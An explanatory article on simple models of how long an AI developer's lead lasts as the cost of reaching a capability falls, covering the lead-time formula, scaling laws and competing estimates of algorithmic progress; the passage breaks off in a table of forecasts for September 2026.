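# How long an AI lead can last when the cost of catching up falls: the simple models

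## What a lead is and why old capabilities get cheaper

AI developers reach the same capabilities at different times. For example, one company trains a model that can find security holes in large programs, and others do the same months or years later, often with less money. The leader is the developer that reaches a capability first, and the follower is a developer with a smaller budget that reaches it later. The lead time, T, is the calendar time between these two dates. Either developer could be a company, a government programme or a university group.

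T has a limit because old achievements get cheaper to repeat. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of image classification. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. So a follower that cannot afford to train a model like the leader's today can wait until the cost falls far enough. Simple models of AI leads use this fall in cost to estimate how many months or years a lead can last.

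Dangerous capabilities are the main reason to estimate how long a lead lasts. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the short window between a rich developer's discovery of a capability and the moment when many poorer groups can reproduce it the "critical period". In that window the leader can warn governments, and defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything like it. For hacking skills the window looks short, because open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are 6-7 months behind closed ones (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Regulators have a slower problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a legal cap on training computation stops working once a dangerous model can be trained with less computation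 than the cap allows, and that capping would probably become hopeless if a single consumer chip were enough. The other worry is that one actor could gain a decisive advantage, an edge that lets it prevail over its rivals before they catch up. It is far from obvious whether a lead of a given length allows that. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two powers that agree to pause AI development. A follower that cheats overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader, once it restarts, still gets first to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, so the cheating is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

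### The price of a fixed capability

Measuring how the cost of an AI capability changes over the years requires a fixed capability, meaning a level of performance that stays the same. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, borrowed this idea from ordinary computer science, where people judge a sorting method by how many steps it needs to sort a list completely. AI researchers had mostly reported better scores, which are hard to compare because a five-point gain from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much harder to achieve than one from 89% to 94%. Hernandez and Brown instead fixed the score and counted the computation needed to reach it.

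In an invented example, a developer in year 0 trains the first model that passes a certain law exam. The training takes 1,000 units of computation at $60,000 a unit, for a total of $60 million. A year later, someone wants a model that only has to pass the same exam. By then, researchers have found methods that need only 250 units, and newer chips have lowered the price of a unit to $40,000, so the training costs $10 million. At the same rate of decline, it costs about $1.7 million a year after that. The factor by which the cost of a capability falls each year, six in this example, is called the cost-decline factor, g.

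In the example, hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, rose by a factor of 1.5. Algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a fixed capability needs less computation, rose by a factor of 4. The total cost is the number of units of computation times the price per unit, so the two factors multiply to give g = 1.5 × 4 = 6. Pilz and colleagues write the same relation as two functions applied in sequence. The first gives the computation an investment buys, which depends on hardware, and the second gives the performance that computation yields, which depends on algorithms. Both functions improve with time.

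The research group Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate uses the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, which can differ considerably from speeds on real workloads.

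Hernandez and Brown measured progress in algorithms by retraining a series of image classifiers and recording how much computation each one took to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in neural networks. By 2019 the computation needed had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period. As an illustration, multiplying the two gives a fall of nearly 500-fold in seven years, or a g of about 2.4. That is slow compared with recent language models, for which Barnett cites estimates of 3 to 60 times a year from algorithms alone.

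Prices in dollars can fall faster than these two trends suggest. In DawnBench, a public contest, entrants cut the cost of training a classifier to the level of ResNet-50, a later and better network than AlexNet, from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. The cost fell by a factor of 184, while Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold saving in computation at the same level of accuracy. Cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of the chips explain part of the difference. But a follower also has to pay for experiments and salaries, which Hernandez and Brown leave out because they count only the computation in the final training run. They also leave out the cost of inference, which is running the model once it is trained.

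This progress also helps the leader. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, by which a given performance costs less each year, from a performance effect, by which a given budget buys more performance each year. The leader benefits from the performance effect and has also been raising its budget. Training computation for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A follower can therefore match what the leader could do two years ago and still be behind.

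### Scaling laws and effective compute

The size of a lead depends on what extra computation achieves. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its prediction error measures how badly it does this. Researchers have found a fairly regular pattern, called a scaling law, in which more computation lowers this error, but by less each time. If each tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of the error, three increases lower an error of 1.00 to 0.80, then 0.64, then 0.51. The reductions shrink from 0.20 to 0.16 to 0.13, although each step needs ten times the computation of the one before.

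Exam scores follow a related curve. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted one to the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their estimate implies that ten times the computation multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, so a model that scores 50% would rise to 69% with the first tenfold increase, 83% with the second and 91% with the third. Individual models scatter widely around the curve, and computation explained only about a third of the variation in scores across the sample.

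A better method shifts the curve, so that reaching the same error takes less computation. Effective compute is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it counts gains from both larger training runs and better methods. Hernandez and Brown arrived at it by asking how much computation a developer using the methods of 2012 would have needed to match the models of 2018 through scale alone. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in between, and each unit of computation went about 25 times further, so effective compute rose about 7.5-million-fold. They flagged this as the speculative part of their paper, and the factor of 25 comes from image recognition alone.

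Using a single number assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. It compares the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in a very small training run and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. If that pattern holds, a leader that can do large training runs gains more from the same invention than a follower limited to small ones, and a model that assumes the same efficiency for both makes catching up look easier than it is. The evidence is thin, because the experiments were tiny and applying the result to modern training runs means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

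### Catching up and moving the frontier

Algorithmic progress also has two rates, and confusing them makes any estimate of a lead unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes them. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to repeat a capability someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the yearly gain that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given amount of computation. Researchers can measure catch-up progress from release dates, test scores and estimates of training computation. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it involves a comparison with a model nobody built, such as a gigantic one using 2012 methods, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models.

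The follower depends on catch-up progress, and there are good reasons to expect it to be the faster kind. Once the leader succeeds, everyone knows the goal is reachable and worth the money. Methods spread through publications, leaks and employees who change jobs. A strong model can also produce training data for weaker ones. In the purest form of this, called distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated and took about 3% of the computation, according to Epoch AI. Distillation requires an existing model to imitate, so it can help a follower reach the frontier's old position but can't take the leader past the current frontier.

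The spread of methods is probably the weakest of these reasons now. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers used computation up to 61 times as efficiently as others, which would be surprising if all developers had each other's methods.

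In the same data, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the differences in performance among the best models to computation, which grew nearly 5,000-fold at the top over the period. They then fixed a low score, 15% on the broad MMLU-Pro exam after a correction for guessing, and looked for the smallest model that could reach it. The computation required fell 50-fold among the main developers and close to 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Better methods therefore contributed modestly to gains at the top but greatly reduced the computation needed to reach a low score. The figures are rough because the computation behind several closed models is estimated by outsiders and the sample leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Computation remained the main factor at the top when they dropped the models with the most doubtful estimates.

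Hernandez and Brown give a reason not to conclude that frontier progress is always slow, which is that the largest reductions in computation may come before anyone can observe them. For example, DQN, an early game-playing system, could easily have needed a thousand times AlphaGo's computation or more to play Go as well as AlphaGo. No one tried scaling it up that far, so that gain is missing from records of how the computation needed to catch up has fallen.

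### Three ways to measure a lead

A developer's lead can be measured in calendar time, effective compute or performance. In calendar time, the lead is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. In effective compute, it is the ratio of the leader's to the follower's, such as ten to one. In performance, it is the difference between their scores, or their errors, on the same date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses calendar time, and put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the average gap between open and closed models both as 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index and as about four months.

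Such figures can be converted into one another by a fixed factor only while the rate of progress stays constant. Suppose there are two developers, Alder and Birch. Alder has 10 units of effective compute in year 0, and Birch always has a tenth as much as Alder. For two years, both developers' compute grows tenfold a year. Then money gets tighter, and each tenfold increase takes two years. Their errors follow the scaling law above, with an error of 1.00 at one unit.

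| | Year 1 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's effective compute | 100 | 100,000 |
| Birch's effective compute | 10 | 10,000 |
| Ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Alder's lead in calendar time | 1 year | 2 years |
| Alder's error | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Birch's error | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Performance gap | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Alder's lead has doubled in calendar time, halved in performance and stayed the same in effective compute. A journalist could therefore report that Birch is falling behind or catching up, depending on whether they compared dates or test scores.

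A lead can be measured in calendar time in two ways. The lag is the time since the leader passed the follower's present level. Catch-up time, Gan's term, is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. Gan assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted, because there is less and less to copy as the gap closes. If both sides pause for two years while their stocks of chips keep growing, the performance gap does not change, but the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7.

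## The basic bound: a constant yearly fall in cost

A first estimate of how long a lead can last needs only two numbers: how much less the follower can spend, and how fast costs fall. Pilz and colleagues worked out the reasoning without estimating either number. They adapted it from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which is about what would happen to companies with huge stores of data if AI systems could learn from less of it. Tucker and colleagues found that this improvement would help smaller rivals catch up, but would also give the big companies better systems.

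### From spending to performance

Tucker and colleagues start from a function P, where P(x) is the performance a system reaches with x units of training data. More data always raises performance, though past some point each extra unit adds less. A better method can act like a fixed bonus of k units of data for everybody, which turns P(x) into P(x + k), or like multiplying everybody's data by a factor a, which turns P(x) into P(a × x).

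Pilz and colleagues use money instead of data. Their hardware function H turns an investment of i dollars into computation, and their algorithm function A turns that computation into performance p, so p = A(H(i)). As both improve, the graph of performance against investment shifts left (the access effect) and up (the performance effect).

Their example has a large investor at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget and an individual with very little money. Capability X appears once a model's performance passes a threshold that nobody can reach at the start. The large investor gets X after one round of improvements, the company after two and the individual after three. By then the large investor's models perform far better than any the other two can afford. Every improvement helps all three, so capabilities spread while the order stays the same. Tucker and colleagues reached the same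 result for data, finding that better methods don't change the ranking of developers as long as they all have the same algorithms and keep the same resources.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provided a test of this reasoning when it trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the computation used for comparable models. Many commentators concluded that AI companies would now need fewer chips. Epoch AI argued the opposite in an essay. DeepSeek's main inventions should also work in the largest training runs, so they have a performance effect and make big runs more attractive. Distillation, by contrast, mostly has an access effect. Epoch AI also noted that spending on AI computation rose more than a thousandfold during years of rapid algorithmic progress. This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the spending, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that efficiency always reduces spending.

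### Adding a rate

Pilz and colleagues assume that efficiency improves but don't specify by how much, so their model gives an order of arrival but no dates. The simplest way to get dates is to add an assumption they do not make, that the cost of any capability falls by the same factor g every year. A dollar spent t years from now then achieves what g^t dollars achieve today. This is the multiplying version of Tucker and colleagues' function, with money in place of data.

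Suppose the leader spends an amount C to reach a capability, and the follower has C/R. After t years the capability costs C/g^t. The follower can afford it once C/g^t has fallen to C/R, which happens when g^t = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the lead time:

T = ln R / ln g

For example, if costs fall tenfold a year, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's money has to wait two years for costs to fall a hundredfold. The table gives T for other values.

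| Spending ratio | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 2 | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2.8 months | 2.0 months |
| R = 10 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 9.2 months | 6.7 months |
| R = 100 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

The row for R = 2 also shows how long the cost takes to halve. Each doubling of R adds one halving time to the lead, however large R already is. Outspending rivals is therefore an expensive way to gain time. At g = 10, a leader that wants one more year has to multiply its spending advantage by ten.

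The lead therefore depends more on g than on R. At g = 10, misjudging the follower's budget by a factor of two changes the estimated lead by less than four months. But published estimates of g run from about 3 to 60, and over that range the lead over a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget shrinks from two years to less than seven months.

The formula no longer contains the performance function, because the follower is waiting for a price to fall, and how much performance an extra dollar buys doesn't affect the wait. The wait does depend on the assumption that progress cuts the cost by a constant factor each year. If progress instead cut the cost by a fixed $25 million a year, a $100 million capability would become affordable to a follower with $10 million after 3.6 years, and to one with $1 million only four months later. Researchers generally describe the trends they measure with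 halving or doubling times, which fit a constant factor better than a fixed dollar amount.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already published a constant-rate projection in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024). The projection assumes that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years and that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. These rates are yearly factors of 1.39 and 2.69, which multiply to give a g of about 3.7. CNAS projected that the capabilities of a $10 billion model in 2028 would cost $160 million after three years and $10 million after five. The formula gives 3.1 and 5.2 years for the same falls in cost, which is close given the rounding. CNAS's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency ran from 5.3 to 13 months. Even with the other rate held fixed, that range puts the lead over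 a follower with a tenth of the money between 1.2 and 2.4 years.

### Budgets that grow

The formula so far holds the follower's budget constant. If the budget instead grows by a factor f each year, the follower has f^t times as much money after t years, while the cost has fallen by g^t. The two meet when (gf)^t = R, so

T = ln R / ln(gf)

Growth in the follower's budget thus has the same effect as a faster fall in costs. In an invented example, the leader spends $1 billion on a model when the follower has $100 million, and costs fall tenfold a year. With a constant budget, the follower needs a year to match the model. If its budget grows by half each year (f = 1.5), it needs about ten months.

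Growth in the leader's budget doesn't change the lead it has from its current model, because the leader has already paid for that model, but it raises R for the next one. If the leader's budget grows by a factor of l each year, R is multiplied by l/f annually, and the lead on each new capability lengthens by ln(l/f) / ln(gf) years per year. In the example, a leader that triples its spending every year lengthens its lead by about three months each year.

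| Year the leader reaches the capability | Leader's spending | Follower's budget that year | R | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100 million | 10 | 10 months |
| 1 | $3 billion | $150 million | 20 | 13 months |
| 2 | $9 billion | $225 million | 40 | 16 months |
| 4 | $81 billion | $506 million | 160 | 22 months |

If both budgets grew at the same rate, R would stay at 10 and the lead would stay at its starting length. If the follower's budget grew faster, each lead would be shorter than the last.

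The growth rate of leaders' budgets is uncertain. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest investors doubled their spending on training every two years. CNAS put the doubling time for the cost of the largest training runs at 9.7 months, or a factor of about 2.4 a year. With CNAS's g of 3.7 and a follower whose budget doesn't grow, that rate would lengthen the lead by nearly eight months every year. Spending can't grow this fast for long, since a single training run would cost $50 billion by 2030 on CNAS's projection. When the leader's spending growth slows, the lead lengthens more slowly.

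### When the follower needs longer

T is an upper bound on how long the lead lasts only if the follower can use better methods as they appear, can buy chips at the going price, and starts training as soon as it can afford to. It then catches up by time T through its own efforts, and any shortcut only makes this happen sooner. If any of these conditions fails, the lead can last longer than T.

Secrecy protects a lead by lowering g for the follower. Pilz and colleagues expect leading developers to keep many of their algorithmic advances to themselves. Some, such as Google, also design their own chips, which their internal teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than outside customers. In the extreme case, no methods leak and the follower discovers none itself, so its costs fall only as the chips on the market improve. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI estimates for performance per dollar,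 a follower with a tenth of the money would need 5.8 years to catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that followers still catch up eventually as long as shared progress doesn't stop altogether. This is because any g above 1 gives a finite T, but a six-year lead may be long enough for the leader's purposes.

A small follower may gain less than a large one even from methods that everyone knows. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, developers that kept scaling up with the frontier became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers' algorithmic progress was much closer to the rate of hardware progress. For example, if better methods and better chips each cut a small follower's costs by a factor of 1.5 a year, g would be about 2.2, and a tenfold gap in spending would take 2.9 years to close.

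*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which a better algorithm stops helping once it has outgrown the computation available to run it. Capability equals computation multiplied by algorithmic quality, but quality counts only up to the amount of computation. A leader with 100 units of computation and algorithms of quality 20 has a capability of 2,000. A follower with 10 units cannot exceed 10 × 10 = 100, however good its algorithms become. It needs about 45 units to match the leader, so it must wait for cheaper chips or find more money. The same paper suggests a reason not to rely too heavily on this model. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were working on large runs. If computation became scarce, they might find more methods that suit small runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

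Restrictions on chips both raise R and lower g. The United States has limited the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and CNAS considered a developer that could buy nothing better than the chips of 2020. It estimated that by 2027 this developer would pay about ten times as much as its rivals for the same training run. Even if it had as much money as the leader, it could buy only a tenth as much training, so R = 10. Its costs would fall only through better algorithms, so g = 2.7. The formula then gives a lead of 2.3 years, in line with CNAS's conclusion that restricted developers would be two to three years behind. If the developer had only a tenth of the leader's money, R would be 100 and the lead 4.7 years.

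Some of CNAS's other figures make catching up under these restrictions look too easy. In one projection, algorithmic progress alone cuts the cost of a training run from $120 billion to $600 million in four years, but halving the cost every 8.4 months would only cut it to about $2.3 billion. The $600 million figure is roughly what the calculation gives when it also includes better chips, which this developer can't buy.

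Even a follower with enough money, chips and knowledge needs time to assemble a team, prepare data and train the model. If this takes a fixed time d after the follower can afford the project, the lead becomes T + d. If d is six months and R = 10, the lead grows from 25 months to 31 when g = 3, and from about 7 months to 13 when g = 60. The faster costs fall, the larger the share of the lead that d makes up. When both developers have the same budget, T is zero and d is the whole lead. A follower that sees the price falling can prepare early and avoid part of the delay.

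A company that can afford to catch up may also choose not to try. Pilz and colleagues expect many smaller companies to specialise in areas such as finance or coding assistance rather than compete directly with the leaders. A capability can then stay with the leader long after others could have paid for it.

### When the follower gets there sooner

The formula also assumes that the follower trains its own model from scratch. If the leader publishes its model's weights, it immediately loses its lead in that model's capabilities over everyone who can afford to run the model. Pilz and colleagues stress that this is irreversible.

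Followers can publish models too. CNAS argues that as training gets cheaper, it becomes increasingly likely that someone who can afford to train a model is also willing to give it away. For the poorest followers, this matters more than their own budgets. At g = 10, a university group with a ten-thousandth of the leader's money would have to wait four years before it could afford to train an equivalent model. If a company with a tenth of the leader's money trains one after a year and publishes it, the university group gets it then.

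Copying from a model's outputs saves less, because the follower still has to train something. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It argued that such copying gives competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, but the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI later reached a similar conclusion in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). In the formula, copying that cuts the follower's cost to a fifth also cuts R to a fifth. At g = 10 this takes about eight months off the lead, so a follower with a tenth of the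 money would need less than four months instead of a year.

Theft has the same effect as publication, but only for the thief. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that normal training leaves many copies spread over many chips. Once someone has taken a copy, it is very hard to stop it from spreading further. A leader that plans around T is therefore also relying on its own security.

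### How long a developer stays in front

T limits how long the leader can be the only one with a given capability, but not how long it can stay ahead. In the example with growing budgets, the follower matches the $1 billion model after ten months, but two months later the leader finishes its $3 billion model, which the follower has yet to match.

In Gan's model, a follower that has nearly closed the gap can rely only on its own research, so it never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as that research. In his main scenario, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. Because research speed grows only with the square root of the computation put into it, the leader could stay in front by devoting less than 1% of its computation to research, instead of the usual half, though its lead would still shrink. These numbers depend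 on the follower's assumed lag and catch-up time, so they illustrate the mechanism and aren't a forecast.

Gan's model also shows a weakness in assuming a constant g. About 81% of the follower's progress at the start of his scenario comes from the leader's knowledge, so the follower's costs would fall more slowly if the leader stopped advancing. The formula for T doesn't account for this, because it keeps g the same whatever the leader does. The formula is safer to use when several developers are advancing the frontier than when one developer produces most of the advances and might stop.

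A leader can also run out of new capabilities to reach. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better system is of little use. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. A leader at the ceiling gains nothing more from the performance effect, but the access effect continues. Each follower reaches the ceiling after its own T, so for that task T does limit how long the leader stays in front. Even without a ceiling, diminishing returns can shrink the performance gap.

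However, performance can seem to have reached a ceiling when it hasn't. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system that performs a task correctly 99% of the time. Raising this to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points, but the system can then do an average of 999 tasks before its first mistake, up from 99. For work in which one error ruins the result, a leader with this advantage is about ten times better.

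A leader may also keep its market after losing its technical lead. Pilz and colleagues mention Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software. Customers who depend on those products may stay with Google's model even when a rival's is just as good.

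## How fast catch-up costs fall: estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The lead time depends mostly on g, and the most uncertain part of g is how fast the computation needed for training falls. The estimate of 60 times a year comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which Aaron Scher published through MIRI on 24 December 2025. He had previously assumed a threefold fall each year, but from models released between 2023 and 2025 he estimated that the fall was between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

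### A line for each test score

Scher took figures for training computation from Epoch AI and test scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs AI models through benchmarks and averages the results into an "Intelligence Index", which covered ten tests at the time. For each index score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, he listed the models that reached it in order of release and kept those that had taken less computation to train than any earlier model on the list. He then plotted their computation on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitted a line through the points. On such a plot, computation that falls by the same factor every year forms a straight line.

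For a score of 20, the list starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and has eight entries by July 2025. The line through them falls 8.6-fold a year. Other scores give very different rates.

| Index score | Models on the line | Yearly fall in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold |
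| 40 | 6 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | 6-fold |

The median of these rates is 16-fold a year, which means the computation needed halves every 2.9 months. Scher's headline figure is a weighted mean of 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60, or a halving every two months. He gave more weight to scores with many models on the line and none to scores above 45. He averaged the slopes of the lines because a plain average of the yearly multiples would be about 2,500.

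Even so, the line for a score of 45 strongly affects the mean. Without it, the mean under the same weights is a fall of about 25-fold a year, while the median stays at 16, so the median is the safer figure. Scher, who also takes earlier studies into account, estimates a fall of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### A check on two Qwen models

Scher checked the rate against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The older one, Qwen2.5-72B, has 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and was trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. With 10% added for the later stages of training, the total is 8.6 × 10^24 operations. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later, scored higher, and took 7.8 × 10^23 operations to train.

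The newer model thus needed an eleventh of the computation. At 57-fold a year, an elevenfold fall should take ln 11 / ln 57 years, or 7.1 months, close to the actual 7.5 months. At the median rate of 16-fold a year, it should have taken 10.4 months.

One pair of models is weak evidence, and Scher chose these two partly because both were among the most efficient models when they came out. The newer one is also a reasoning model. It generated about 60 million tokens on the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimates that the runs cost roughly $38 and $3.40 respectively. So the newer model took an eleventh of the computation to train but cost about eleven times as much to run on the test. Reasoning can't account for the whole reduction in training computation, though, because the base versions of the two models, which hadn't yet been trained to reason or follow instructions,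 performed about equally well on separate benchmarks.

### Objections to the 60-fold figure

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments that the result came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, which makes almost any later model look like a great advance. Grok 3 is the first point on the line for a score of 45. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less computation, and Scher agrees that nobody improved methods tenfold in that week. But when Scher left out both models, the weighted mean fell only from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew the claim, but noted that the drop in the mean was large for what was probably the effect of one model.

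Shah also suggested using two rates, one for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. A wasteful leader has a high R because it overspent, and costs then seem to fall quickly because others can easily avoid its waste. The formula for T will therefore underestimate the lead if R comes from an efficient leader and g from data that include wasteful ones.

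Missing models can have a similar effect. Scher left out many closed models because there were no good estimates of their training computation. OpenAI's o1, for example, would have been the first to reach Grok 3's level, plausibly with less computation, which would have made that line less steep. At the bottom of the scale, GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo had already passed 5. Shah usually expects the absence of closed models to make such estimates too low, so it isn't clear whether the overall estimate is too high or too low.

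The estimates of computation contain errors, and a method that takes the lowest figure at each score tends to pick models whose computation was underestimated. An early version of the analysis gave a fall of about 200-fold a year because the database had wrong entries for a couple of models, which Scher later corrected. When he used only the estimates that Epoch AI rates as confident, he got a weighted mean of 47-fold and a median of 13-fold.

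Shah was also concerned that a later model can match an earlier one's test score without matching its abilities, because developers increasingly tune their models to popular benchmarks and test questions end up in training data. Scher accepts this as a limitation. His index probably also favours recent models because it includes tasks that involve using software tools, which almost nobody trained models to do in 2023. Epoch AI thinks Shah's concern should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast estimates, because models do generalise beyond the tests to some extent.

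Scher and Shah disagree most about reasoning models. Scher counts reasoning as algorithmic progress, just as he would count the Transformer. Shah objects that training computation used to be a good measure of what a capability costs, but reasoning moves part of the cost to inference, where this method doesn't count it. Scher replies that running a model usually costs little compared with what it can do, and cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah thinks running costs matter for the hardest economically useful tasks today. Scher's argument seems stronger for a follower that wants to use a dangerous capability a few times than for one that wants to sell a service to millions of people.

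Despite his objections, Shah agrees that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress.

### Why other methods give lower rates

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction, and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval was about 5 to 14 months, or a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. The study covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and, more recently, to reason. The threefold figure is therefore best read as a historical rate for pre-training alone.

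Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider range of tests. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then described each model's capability, C, with the equation

C = k ln F + b

where F is the training computation, k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With their central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, the fall is about 6-fold a year.

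The result depends heavily on k. When k is small, extra computation adds little capability, so matching a given improvement in methods takes a lot more computation. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three Llama families of four models each. The estimated fall is about 4-fold a year using the Llama 2 family and about 20-fold using Llama 3.1.

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tried a direct method much like Scher's, which looks for models that reach the same narrow band of capability with less and less computation. The rates ran from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median near 10. They considered this method less reliable than their main one because they had little data for it. Scher thinks the main method is the less reliable one, because it estimates k from only twelve models, which is even less data. Neither method has enough data to settle the matter, but the direct one at least measures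 what a follower cares about and doesn't assume a particular equation.

The estimates differ partly because they are based on different models. Ho and colleagues got their 6-fold estimate by tracking the most capable models over time. When they instead tracked the models with the best methods at each date, the estimate rose to about 9-fold. They excluded distilled models from the main analysis, but including them gave about 5-fold, so distillation seems to make little difference to the estimate.

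The statistical methods also rest on assumptions that may be false. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Estimates from within the industry are also on the low side. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about 4-fold a year. Epoch AI's own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

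All these rates measure computation and exclude the falling price of chips. As an illustration, the table multiplies each rate by 1.49, Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly improvement in hardware, and shows how long the leader would stay ahead of a follower with a tenth of its money.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | g with cheaper chips | Lead at R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 4.5 | 18 months |
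| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6-fold | 9 | 13 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct method | 10-fold | 15 | 10 months |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 24 | 9 months |
| Scher, overall view | 20-fold | 30 | 8 months |
| Scher, weighted mean | 57-fold | 85 | 6 months |

Whether catch-up costs fall 10-fold or 57-fold a year, the question that takes up most of the debate, changes the lead by only about four months. The low end of the range matters more, because the lead is 25 months if costs fall 2-fold a year, a rate that both Scher and Epoch AI include in their 80% intervals.

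### The forecasts for September 2026

Scher and Shah both made predictions that could have shown whose estimate was closer. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index, and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Each predicted how little computation it would take to train a model that scored 65 a year later.

| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Yearly fall this implies |
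|---|---|---|---|
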